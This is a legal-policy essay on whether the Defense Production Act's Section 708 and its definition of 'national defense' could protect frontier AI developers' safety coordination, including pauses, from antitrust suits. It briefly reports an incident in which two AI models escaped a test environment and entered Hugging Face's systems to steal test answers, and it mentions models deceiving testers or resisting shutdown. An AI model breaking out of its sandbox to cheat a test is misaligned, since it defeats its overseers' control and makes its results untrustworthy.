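# Whether the Defense Production Act's Definition of National Defense Could Cover Frontier AI Safety Coordination

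## Why would AI developers want a defense under the Defense Production Act?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President steer private industry for the national defense. Section 708 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4558) lets competing companies make "voluntary agreements", with the government taking part and approving the result. Companies that join get a defense against antitrust cases over what they did under the agreement. Some writers on AI policy have suggested that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could use Section 708 to cooperate on safety. Their agreement would have to help provide for the "national defense", which the Act defines to include more than military matters.

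This defense is useful to developers only if antitrust law puts their safety agreements at risk. The risk is small for some agreements, but serious enough for others that a company's lawyers might well advise against signing.

### How US law treats agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, those words would outlaw much of ordinary business, so courts apply them only to unreasonable restraints. In most cases, courts use the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. They treat a few types of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se. In those cases, the plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't defend it by trying to justify it.

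Courts treat agreements among rivals to limit output much like price fixing, because customers similarly end up paying more or going without. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn such agreements outright "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". The Court applied the rule of reason to the football rules, however, because a sports league cannot exist unless rivals agree on some things. AI developers could not easily rely on that exception, since each can build a model without the others' consent. Felstead also counts limits on product development as output restrictions, so an agreement not to train a model could be one even though the model does not exist yet.

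The penalties give even a company that expects to win a reason to be cautious. A successful private plaintiff recovers three times its losses (treble damages), and one lawsuit tends to lead to class actions. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal enforcers have decided to leave a safety agreement alone. Felstead writes that a developer's general counsel has to ask whether the company wants to spend years in court. That prospect discourages even cooperation that would turn out to be lawful.

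### Why public safety has failed as a justification

Developers would naturally want to answer that they made their agreement to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding by forbidding engineers to discuss fees until a client had picked an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that engineers who compete on price do worse work, with results "dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare". The Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

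The society lost because the rule of reason lets judges weigh only harms to competition against benefits to competition. Two rivals that agree to build something neither could build alone can point to a new product in the market, but the engineers could point only to a benefit that came from having less competition. Congress had already decided, by passing the Sherman Act, that competition gives better results, and the Court would not let one industry challenge that decision by arguing that its own work was too dangerous for competition.

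The usual argument for slowing AI development is that racing makes developers skimp on safety, so they should agree to race less. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to this argument than to the same argument from engineers, because the harms from AI could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. The point about third parties seems to me a weak way to distinguish the two cases, since people who drive over a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either.

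 What is left is the sheer size of the possible harm, and the Court in *Professional Engineers* made no exception for large dangers.

### Four kinds of safety coordination

Safety coordination covers very different arrangements, and the antitrust risk rises with how directly an arrangement limits what developers build and sell.

Sharing threat information carries the least risk. One developer might warn the others about a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, or about a hacking group targeting AI companies. These warnings don't reduce any company's output, and they benefit every company's customers. The main danger is that competitors might go on to discuss other topics, such as prices or release dates.

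In joint testing, developers examine one another's models for dangerous capabilities or develop the tests together. They learn more about each other this way, perhaps even about unreleased products, but the work still resembles ordinary joint research. In an earlier Lawfare article, from March 2026, Felstead urged the two federal antitrust enforcers, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to signal that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration among competitors, and several submissions ask for protection for AI safety work.

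Common release thresholds go further. If competing developers agree not to release any model that fails a certain test, they are jointly setting a condition that products must meet to reach customers. They could defend the threshold as a quality standard, and that defense would be stronger if the test were objective and an outside body ran it. But if they all know that a particular company's next model will fail, the threshold works as an agreement to delay that model.

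A coordinated pause carries the most risk. In such a pause, developers agree to stop or delay training or release when a stated condition is met. Felstead treats a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett as the most developed proposal. Under this scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. They resume work when they have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds.

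The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on how developers commit to it. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is low, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. A formal contract to pause could be illegal per se. Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which each developer contracts separately with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds that version easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and some penalty for cheating to hold, but these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

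### How the question became live in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic said through its research institute that it expected to slow or pause frontier development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one developer alone would mostly change who was in front.

The idea gained wider support in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The statement followed an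 incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. But Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario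 Amodei's call to slow down*, Amodei said that governments need only permit the talks, not take part in them. No such waiver existed at the time, and Congress had enacted no exemption.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that Amodei was right. Others suspected a commercial motive. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Altman also disagreed with Amodei on the law. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

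Within days, on 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on executives' statements and press reports, and describe a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As of early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling.

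The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and public statements of a shared opinion may not be enough. Altman's promise about evaluators does not obviously limit anyone's output. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, gave them more useful evidence when he confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though work on safety need not include a deal about pace. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they have little need to. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. Even if a judge rejects this argument, it gives companies a reason to be careful even about asking for permission.

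Amodei published a second essay on the subject on 30 November. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, Parekh (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days. Neither Anthropic's delays nor such a law would raise much of a Section 1 problem, since Anthropic can set its own schedule and companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring. Section 708 might help when developers want to bind one another without a law requiring it, because that does raise a Section 1 problem.

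### What the Act and Section 708 offer

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. The powers over wages and prices, among others, ended in the 1950s, but the President can still require companies to fill defense orders ahead of other work, allocate materials and services, and support new production with loan guarantees and other incentives. Amendments have widened the Act's stated purposes well beyond war. Its opening findings now refer to preparing for "military conflicts, natural or man-caused disasters, or acts of terrorism", and to protecting and restoring critical infrastructure under emergency conditions. They also emphasize American industry's capacity to supply what the country needs.

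Section 708 gives participants in a voluntary agreement a defense to civil and criminal cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The state coverage matters because state attorneys general act independently of the federal government. The defense does not stop anyone from suing. A company that raises it must prove that it acted to develop an agreement that the President initiated, or to carry out one that the government had approved, and that it followed both the statute and the agreement's terms. Once the agreement is in operation, the defense covers only conduct that the agreement specifies or that falls within its scope, and only if the President or a designee has authorized and actively supervised the agreement. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. It is much more limited than the waiver Amodei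 described, under which officials could permit the talks without taking part. But it can cover the negotiations as well as the finished agreement, so companies could discuss a pause under government auspices with less fear that the discussion would become evidence against them.

The defense helps AI developers only if their agreement serves the purpose for which Congress allowed such agreements, which is to "help provide for the national defense". Tanks and vaccines fit that phrase more easily than a promise to test an AI model or delay the next one, so it is an open question whether AI safety counts as "national defense" at all.

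## Who has proposed this route for AI safety, and on what argument?

Very few people have proposed using Section 708 for AI safety. A blog post and a legal memorandum, both from 2024, proposed it as a way for AI developers to cooperate on safety, and a 2025 paper named it as a topic for later research. Most lawyers who have written about AI safety and antitrust since then recommend something else, usually a new statute or guidance from the antitrust agencies. No law review article appears to have discussed Section 708 in relation to AI.

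### The two proposals of 2024

In *The Defence production act and AI policy*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, Nathan Barnard observed that various plans for governing AI rely on explicit agreements between the leading labs, such as a coordinated pause of the kind Alaga and Schuett describe. Barnard thought such an agreement could plausibly be illegal, and even close to criminal, because a few leading firms would be openly agreeing to limit supply, but left the question open because courts judge professional standards under the rule of reason. Barnard pointed to Section 708 as a way around the problem, and noted that the first Trump administration had used it during the Covid-19 pandemic.

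The post does not address whether a pause would help provide for the national defense. Barnard describes the Act's goal as an industrial base strong enough to fight and win any war. A pause seems to fit that goal poorly, since an agreement to stop training a model adds nothing obvious to the industrial base. The pandemic example supports the argument better, because officials used Section 708 for something other than war, but the companies were trying to get more medical supplies to hospitals, not to hold a product back.

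The fullest proposal came four months later from the Institute for Law & AI. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for laws that the government could use to track and license advanced AI without waiting for Congress. They suggested that agreements under Section 708 could cover almost the whole range of safety coordination, including sharing information about dangerous capabilities, joint safety research, shared safety standards, pauses, and an agreed pace for increasing the size of training runs. They thought this cooperation could produce "an effective voluntary pseudo-licensing regime", in which developers would agree to conditions that a licensing law would otherwise impose.

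Bullock and colleagues cover all this in about a paragraph of a long memorandum. Their survey deliberately included too many laws rather than too few, and they warned that some would face serious legal challenges if the government used them as proposed. Their short answer to whether existing law could support a full oversight regime was "no".

They did rate Title VII, the part of the Act that contains Section 708, as already in use for AI and reasonably likely to see more use. But they had Section 705 in mind, which lets the President collect information from companies, so the rating is little evidence of whether anyone would use Section 708. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI appears to have relied on Section 705 to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

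### What other writers recommend

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) covers a similar range of cooperation, from shared incident reports to pauses. It mentions Section 708 only in the conclusion, as a tool that future work could examine. A footnote adds that the section's defense "may shield" companies that cooperate under the Act. The paper does not discuss whether AI safety would count as national defense.

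Felstead mainly wants Congress to build on two existing statutes. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit their liability to actual rather than treble damages. Felstead thinks this statute probably covers developers who design safety tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses, with a transparent process, a time limit and a way to review the decision. The other statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats.

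Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would be quicker, but Felstead acknowledges its limits. The agencies' collaboration guidelines, which they withdrew in December 2024, gave assurance mainly to groups with no more than 20% of a market, or to research projects with at least three independent rivals. Leading AI developers would struggle to meet either condition. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the answer states only what the department currently intends, and the department can still sue later. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) repeats these recommendations without mentioning the Defense Production Act. Felstead's June article on pauses discusses existing legal tools but also omits Section 708.

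*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published by Just Security in August 2026, argues that guidance would not be enough, because federal agencies cannot stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. It recommends the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which one member of each party in each chamber introduced in July. The writers had developed an earlier legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the bill's sponsors. The bill would protect developers that share information about listed AI security risks, help one another deal with them, or coordinate delays in developing or releasing a model. The risks include help with biological weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or switch it off. Because the bill names these risks, nobody would need to show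 that they fall under "national defense".

The article never mentions Section 708, which is a little surprising because the defense it provides covers private suits and state claims. Section 708 also needs no new law, whereas Felstead considers action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

Another route also avoids Congress. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. Under a doctrine dating from 1943, that law generally does not reach conduct that a state has clearly chosen to allow and actively supervises. A state would not have to show any connection to national defense.

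Others think existing law already leaves developers considerable room to coordinate. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (September 2026), Miller argues that developers can do more together than the debate over a waiver suggests, and that several existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, told the antitrust agencies that they should ordinarily judge coordination on standards and safety testing under the rule of reason, with safe harbors where appropriate. A separate Mercatus Center paper on the Act and AI mentions voluntary agreements only in passing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel in November whether safety cooperation fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer agency guidance.

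The developers' requests have been less specific. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, quotes Amodei's request that the government "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. Section 708 would suit mediation quite well because officials take part in making the agreement. But according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (October 2026), AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much larger measure, a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

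### The argument in four premises

Neither Barnard nor Bullock and colleagues set out their argument formally. To support an agreement under Section 708, it needs four premises:

1. Coordination among frontier AI developers would reduce a grave risk.
2. Antitrust law deters developers from coordinating.
3. Section 708 would remove that deterrent.
4. The Act's definition of national defense is broad enough to cover the coordination.

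People who prefer a new statute or agency guidance mostly accept the first two, so those have had by far the most discussion.

**Coordination would reduce a grave risk.** Amodei argues that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. Felstead adds that public appeals have not achieved this. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs to pause large training runs for six months, but no lab paused. Each lab could reasonably doubt that the others would pause too.

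The case for coordination is weaker if important developers stay outside it. Anthropic itself warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Just Security cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Meserole said the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. A long pause by American companies alone could use up that lead. Sharing information about how foreign labs extract capabilities would help preserve it, so coordination is easier to defend when it involves sharing information than when it involves a pause.

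**Antitrust law deters coordination.** Some of the best evidence again comes from Meserole, who testified that the Forum's members had been wary of discussing even how to spot distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed countering it at all. Some of the companies' reluctance may have other causes, and the Just Security article accepts that competition and personal rivalries also play a part. Hanley and Rao (2026) go much further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

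Developers have also cooperated to some extent under current law. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain that limit. Felstead also thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration short of a pause, so the main deterrent to much of this work is the prospect of a lawsuit, even one the developers would probably win.

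Supporters overstate the protection when they argue that Section 708 would remove the antitrust deterrent. Bullock and colleagues describe a defense against any antitrust suit for "all actions taken in furtherance of" an approved agreement. The Justice Department more cautiously calls it a "limited antitrust defense" in describing agreements it has approved among nuclear fuel companies. A developer must show that it kept to the agreement's terms, so the defense would probably reassure its lawyers more about a carefully written testing program than about informal calls between researchers.

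Speed may be a problem too. Just Security says that formal contracts are often unsuitable for fast-moving safety work, and that getting the antitrust agencies' opinion through existing procedures often takes months. An agreement that needs government participation and approval could easily have the same problems, although developers could use it to share urgent warnings once it was running. The President or a designee would also have to want the agreement, and an administration that calls the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging" may not want one.

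The least analyzed premise is that the Act's definition of national defense is broad enough to cover frontier AI safety coordination. Barnard assumes it, and Felstead leaves the question to others. Bullock and colleagues argue that AI falls within the Act's idea of national defense, but they do so in a footnote about Section 705, which grants the power to collect information.

They were answering critics of Biden's order, who said that AI was not a national emergency and that the Act was about production, not restriction. They replied that Section 705 requires no emergency. At most, the information has to be relevant to the national defense, and they thought information about frontier AI probably was. They cited Congress's broad definition of the term and a White House science council's list of technologies potentially significant to national security, which included "safe and/or secure AI".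 To the objection about production, they replied that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. As a precedent, they cited a 2018 Commerce Department study of the supply chain for the C-17, a military transport aircraft, which included more than ten pages on manufacturers' security spending.

This is a good defense of a reporting requirement, but it only partly applies to Section 708. Information about a technology can be relevant to national defense even if a particular agreement among its makers does not help national defense. The comparison with manufacturing supports joint testing and perhaps common release thresholds, since a company that tests its product is still making it. It does not support a pause, in which companies agree to temporarily stop making the product.

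Bullock and colleagues came closer to what Section 708 requires when they discussed the President's power under Title I of the Act to prioritize defense orders and allocate materials. Official guidance allows the use of those powers against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, and they observed that frontier AI might soon pose risks related to all four. That observation could support an argument for Section 708, though they did not make one. They also noted that during the pandemic the government had used its priority powers to stimulate production, not to prevent or regulate it.

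Both Bullock and colleagues and Felstead also leave out a condition when they quote Section 708. They begin at the words that let the President "consult with representatives of industry", but the same sentence in the U.S. Code (*Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*) first requires the President to find conditions that "may pose a direct threat" to the national defense or to its preparedness programs. So even if the definition were broad enough to include AI safety, the President or a designee would still have to find a possible direct threat, and neither Bullock and colleagues nor Felstead says what that threat would be.

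## What does the Act mean by "national defense"?

Officials who want to use Section 708 have to start from the Act's own definition of national defense, in Section 702(14). The version in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, which incorporates amendments up to December 2023, has two sentences. The first covers "programs for" producing or building things for the military or for energy, helping foreign nations with their militaries or critical infrastructure, stockpiling, space and homeland security, plus "any directly related activity". The second adds the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief statute. Congress amended the Act again on 2 September 2026, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Defense Production Act of 1950*, so lawyers drafting an agreement now would need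 to check the current text.

The definition does not mention AI, but it doesn't mention computers or vaccines either. Most of its entries are purposes, so an AI safety agreement would have to serve one of them.

### How much the wording leaves open

In a legal definition, "means" normally introduces a complete list, while "includes" normally introduces examples and leaves room for similar things. The Act's definition of national defense uses "means" in its first sentence and "includes" in its second. The most natural reading is that the second sentence adds two subjects, emergency preparedness and infrastructure protection, to a closed list. If these were only examples of a broader idea of national defense, the list in the first sentence would have little point. An agreement therefore can't qualify just because it makes the country safer.

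The word "programs" narrows the first sentence a little more. It suggests an organized effort, usually the government's, rather than a general goal such as making technology safe. Executive Order 13603, from 2012, is consistent with that reading. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research office of the U.S. Congress, explained in 2023 that the order lets agencies put defense orders ahead of other work only for programs that the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security has determined in writing promote the national defense. That rule doesn't cover voluntary agreements, but developers would still find it easier to defend an agreement that supported an existing program, such as a government effort against biological terrorism, than one that pursued only their own safety aims.

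Section 708 partly offsets this strictness by requiring a looser connection to national defense than other parts of the Act do. Under Title III, the President can give companies financial help only when it is "essential for the national defense", whereas a voluntary agreement under Section 708 need only "help provide for" it. The agreement can therefore support a defense program without being one itself.

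Military production is the least controversial subject on the list. In June 2026, President Trump told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to make voluntary agreements to address "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War*, 2026). AI developers could come close to military production if the armed forces were buying their models. Joint tests for hidden flaws in those models, or shared warnings about attempts to steal them, would then be directly linked to it.

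The link is much weaker for an agreement about consumer chatbots. Lessons from a consumer model might improve the next model, which the military might then buy, but the word "directly" seems meant to exclude such indirect links. Judges also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. The distinction is less clear for general-purpose models, because a developer may sell the same model to the military and to consumers. That helps the case for joint testing more than the case for a pause, because developers who delayed a model that the military wanted would be holding back military production. They would have to argue that an unreliable model would be worse for the military than a delayed one.

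Apart from homeland security, the other subjects in the definition's first sentence offer little support for covering AI safety coordination. AI data centers use a lot of energy, but a safety agreement doesn't produce energy and has no obvious connection to stockpiling or space. The phrase about assistance to foreign nations might cover a program to help allies protect their power grids from AI-assisted attacks.

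The definition could also expire while Section 708 remains in force. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but Section 708 is one of the few parts exempt from this sunset clause. The definition is not on the Congressional Research Service's (2026) list of exempt provisions. Congress let the Act lapse in October 1990 and renewed it retroactively in August 1991. In another such lapse, officials applying Section 708 would presumably have to fall back on the ordinary meaning of "national defense", which most people would take to be mainly military.

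### Homeland security

Congress defined homeland security separately, and all four parts of that definition concern terrorism. The term "includes efforts" to prevent terrorist attacks within the United States, make the country less vulnerable to them, minimize their damage, and recover from them.

Some AI safety work fits the Act's definition well. Developers might agree to test new models for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to warn one another about users who seem to be planning an attack. Officials could describe both measures as efforts to prevent terrorism, within the ordinary meaning of the words. They would not have to show that an attack was certain, since reducing vulnerability to terrorism also counts as national defense.

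Loss of control does not fit the term "terrorism" well. The fear is that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist attempts to correct it or switch it off. Such a system could do enormous damage, but "terrorism" ordinarily means violence that people commit or threaten for political or ideological ends, and a malfunctioning model is more like an industrial accident.

Supporters of a wider reading could point out that Congress wrote "includes" here, not "means", so homeland security might extend to dangers other than terrorism. The difference is easy to miss, and the Congressional Research Service's 2023 report used "means" when paraphrasing the definition. Supporters could add that the Department of Homeland Security already responds to floods and hurricanes through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

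But all four examples in the definition concern terrorism, so anything else it covers should resemble them. Congress also covered accidents and natural disasters separately, under emergency preparedness, and would have had little need to if homeland security already included every serious danger at home. The Act's terms can overlap, since protecting a power station from terrorists would count as both homeland security and infrastructure protection. Still, the definition of homeland security would have to be stretched a long way to cover a runaway AI system.

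Other dangers fall in between. Criminals who use AI for fraud are not terrorists in the usual sense, no matter how much they steal. A foreign government's cyberattack might count as terrorism, depending on its aims and how officials classified it.

Whether a coordinated pause falls under this part of the definition therefore depends on what prompted it. Developers who paused because a model gave real help with making a pathogen could argue that they were trying to prevent a terrorist attack. If the reason was that a model had deceived its testers or tried to avoid being switched off, they would need to rely on emergency preparedness or infrastructure protection instead.

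### How Congress changed the definition

The U.S. Congress (1950) originally defined national defense by who was doing the work. The term covered the "operations and activities" of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other government department "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense", as well as a program of military aid to allies. The definition was partly circular because it included the term being defined. It was also looser than the current wording in one respect, because an indirect connection was enough if it was substantial.

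Congress narrowed the definition in June 1953, as the Korean War and the Act's controls on wages, prices and credit were ending. The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* dropped the word "indirectly" and replaced the old wording with a list: "programs for" military and atomic energy production or construction, military assistance to foreign nations, stockpiling, "and directly related activity". According to a note in the U.S. Code's *Declaration of policy*, the same law rewrote the Act's policy statement to match the Act's "more limited scope". Accounts that describe the definition as only ever growing omit this change. The phrase "directly related" is still in the text.

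Every later change to the list has widened it. Congress added space in 1970. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, it designated energy a "strategic and critical material" in 1980, though in a different part of the Act from the definition, as Nicastro (2024) told a House subcommittee in *Mission Critical*. By 1992, when Congress rewrote all the Act's definitions, "energy" had replaced "atomic energy". The 1992 law also shifted the policy statement toward maintaining the country's industrial and technology base after the Cold War.

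In 1994 Congress added emergency preparedness to the definition, which let presidents use the Act for natural disasters and other national emergencies. The next addition, critical infrastructure protection and restoration, originated in the Senate and was made in 2003 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The House Committee on Financial Services had proposed only minor technical changes and did not change the definition (*Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003*, 2003). Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate banking committee, said that terrorism had become a "central focus" of security planning and that critical infrastructure needed attention (Government Executive, *Senate banking panel speeds defense production bill to floor*, 2003).

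In 2009, Congress expanded the definition to include infrastructure assistance to foreign nations and homeland security. It also took military language out of several neighboring definitions. A "critical component" no longer had to belong to a weapon system or to "military equipment identified by the Secretary of Defense"; it could also belong to other equipment that the President identified as essential to the national security strategy. The "domestic defense industrial base" became the "domestic industrial base". These edits support a broad reading because they suggest that Congress no longer thought of the Act as mainly a law about weapons.

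A 2023 amendment supports the same reading. Congress let some Australian and British companies receive financial help under the Act, but only for a "national defense matter", which it limited to defense articles and materials critical to national security. Congress evidently knew how to write a narrow definition, and it left the general one as broad as before.

The same history can also support a narrow reading, because Congress has added each new subject by name. If "national defense" already covered every threat to the country, Congress would not have needed to add infrastructure in 2003 or homeland security in 2009. On this view, the Act does not cover a new kind of danger until Congress adds it.

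This argument is weaker than it first appears. Legislators often add words to confirm a power that officials already claim. Presidents Trump and Biden both used the Act against Covid-19, yet a 2026 bill would add public health emergency preparedness to the definition, according to Legis1, a website that follows Congress. Few people would conclude from the bill that the pandemic uses were all unlawful. Congress has also mostly added purposes, such as protection from terrorism, rather than technologies, so the absence of "artificial intelligence" is weak evidence that the definition excludes it. It would be stronger evidence if a particular AI danger fit none of the listed purposes. Loss of control, for instance, does not fit one of them, homeland security.

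### The declaration of policy

In Section 2 of the Act, Congress set out its findings and explained how it wanted officials to use their powers. Section 2 can help resolve doubts about what the list in Section 702(14) covers, but it does not add to that list.

Some of the Act's findings and policy declarations favor AI safety agreements. The findings call for programs to respond to "both domestic emergencies and international threats to national defense". Congress also declared that officials should use the Act's powers, which include Section 708, to "reduce the vulnerability of the United States to terrorist attacks". That declaration strongly supports an agreement to keep AI models from helping terrorists. Developers planning joint research could cite a line that calls for "every effort" to foster cooperation between the defense and commercial sectors on research and development.

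Most of Section 2, however, is about the remedies American industry can supply. Frontier AI developers would be asking to use the Act against a danger from their own product, and nothing in the declaration clearly covers that use.

Developers have a reasonable answer for some kinds of coordination. A company that tests models for a government program, or warns others about an attack, supplies a service. The Act's definition of services covers work needed for national defense programs, and its definition of materials includes technical information. But a company does not supply anything by pausing development. Under the declaration, civilian production must sometimes give way, but the text describes diverting materials and facilities "from ordinary use to national defense purposes". Developers could come closer to that description if they used the computing power freed by a pause to test models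 or to build defenses against cyberattacks.

Two other passages weigh against a pause. Congress found that military production depends on the competitiveness of American industry and its ability to make "internationally competitive products". It also asked officials to carry out the Act's plans "with due consideration for promoting efficiency and competition". This cannot rule out every limit on competition, since the Act also gives companies a defense to antitrust suits. But officials who approved a long pause would have to explain how they had considered competition.

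### A narrow reading and a broad one

The most developed narrow reading is in Mehra (2025), a Mercatus Center paper. *Executive Orders on AI* argues that President Biden exceeded the Act when he used it to make AI developers report on their models. Mehra, then a student at Yale Law School, takes the word "means" to show that the definition covers only what it lists, and gives unclear words their ordinary sense. Mehra concludes from the Act's policy declaration, structure and past uses that its purpose is to make sure essential goods and services are available.

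Mehra thinks a lawful order on AI would need a concrete connection to national defense, a specific and identifiable threat, and measures tied to "tangible defense needs". Vague worries about AI's effects on society would not be enough. Mehra also notes that AI is not in short supply, and argues that the United States would handicap itself by slowing its own developers during a technology race. A coordinated pause would almost certainly fail Mehra's test.

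The emphasis on tangible things is the weakest part of the argument. Congress counted "technical information" as a material in the original 1950 Act, and the Act's current definition of critical infrastructure covers systems "whether physical or cyber-based". Past presidents may have used the Act mostly for physical goods because those were in short supply.

Mehra's own examples also include some safety work, such as requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, like cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. If the government may order companies to do this, they can probably also agree to do it together. Mehra objects to using the Act against "speculative" future dangers, but accepts that manufacturers can make voluntary agreements to plan for future crises. The objection to acting early is therefore weaker against Section 708 agreements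 than it was against Biden's order.

The Congressional Research Service describes the Act's scope much more broadly. It concludes that the Act's powers now extend to preparing for and recovering from "hazards, terrorist attacks, and other national emergencies", and calls this a substantial expansion of the original definition. Its nonmilitary examples include getting natural gas to utilities facing blackouts in 2001, supporting hurricane protection in Louisiana in 2013 and helping Puerto Rico recover from disaster in 2017. During the pandemic, agencies used the Act's priority powers at least 73 times between March 2020 and September 2021. The Biden administration later used the Act to speed up deliveries of baby formula and to support the manufacture of heat pumps.

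Mehra thinks the baby formula order and Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic were both unlawful. The Congressional Research Service takes no position. Nicastro, one of its analysts, told Congress that some commentators believed certain uses of the Act had exceeded its intent, while others defended them as proper responses to major crises. The record of past uses is good evidence of what officials have been willing to call national defense, but weaker evidence of what the law allows.

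It also supports some AI agreements better than others. Presidents have treated a very wide range of problems as national defense, but their view of how companies can help has stayed fairly traditional. As in the pandemic, the government generally wanted more of something or wanted it sooner. Sharing threat information and testing models jointly fit that tradition reasonably well, since companies would be providing something the country needed, but a pause would be new.

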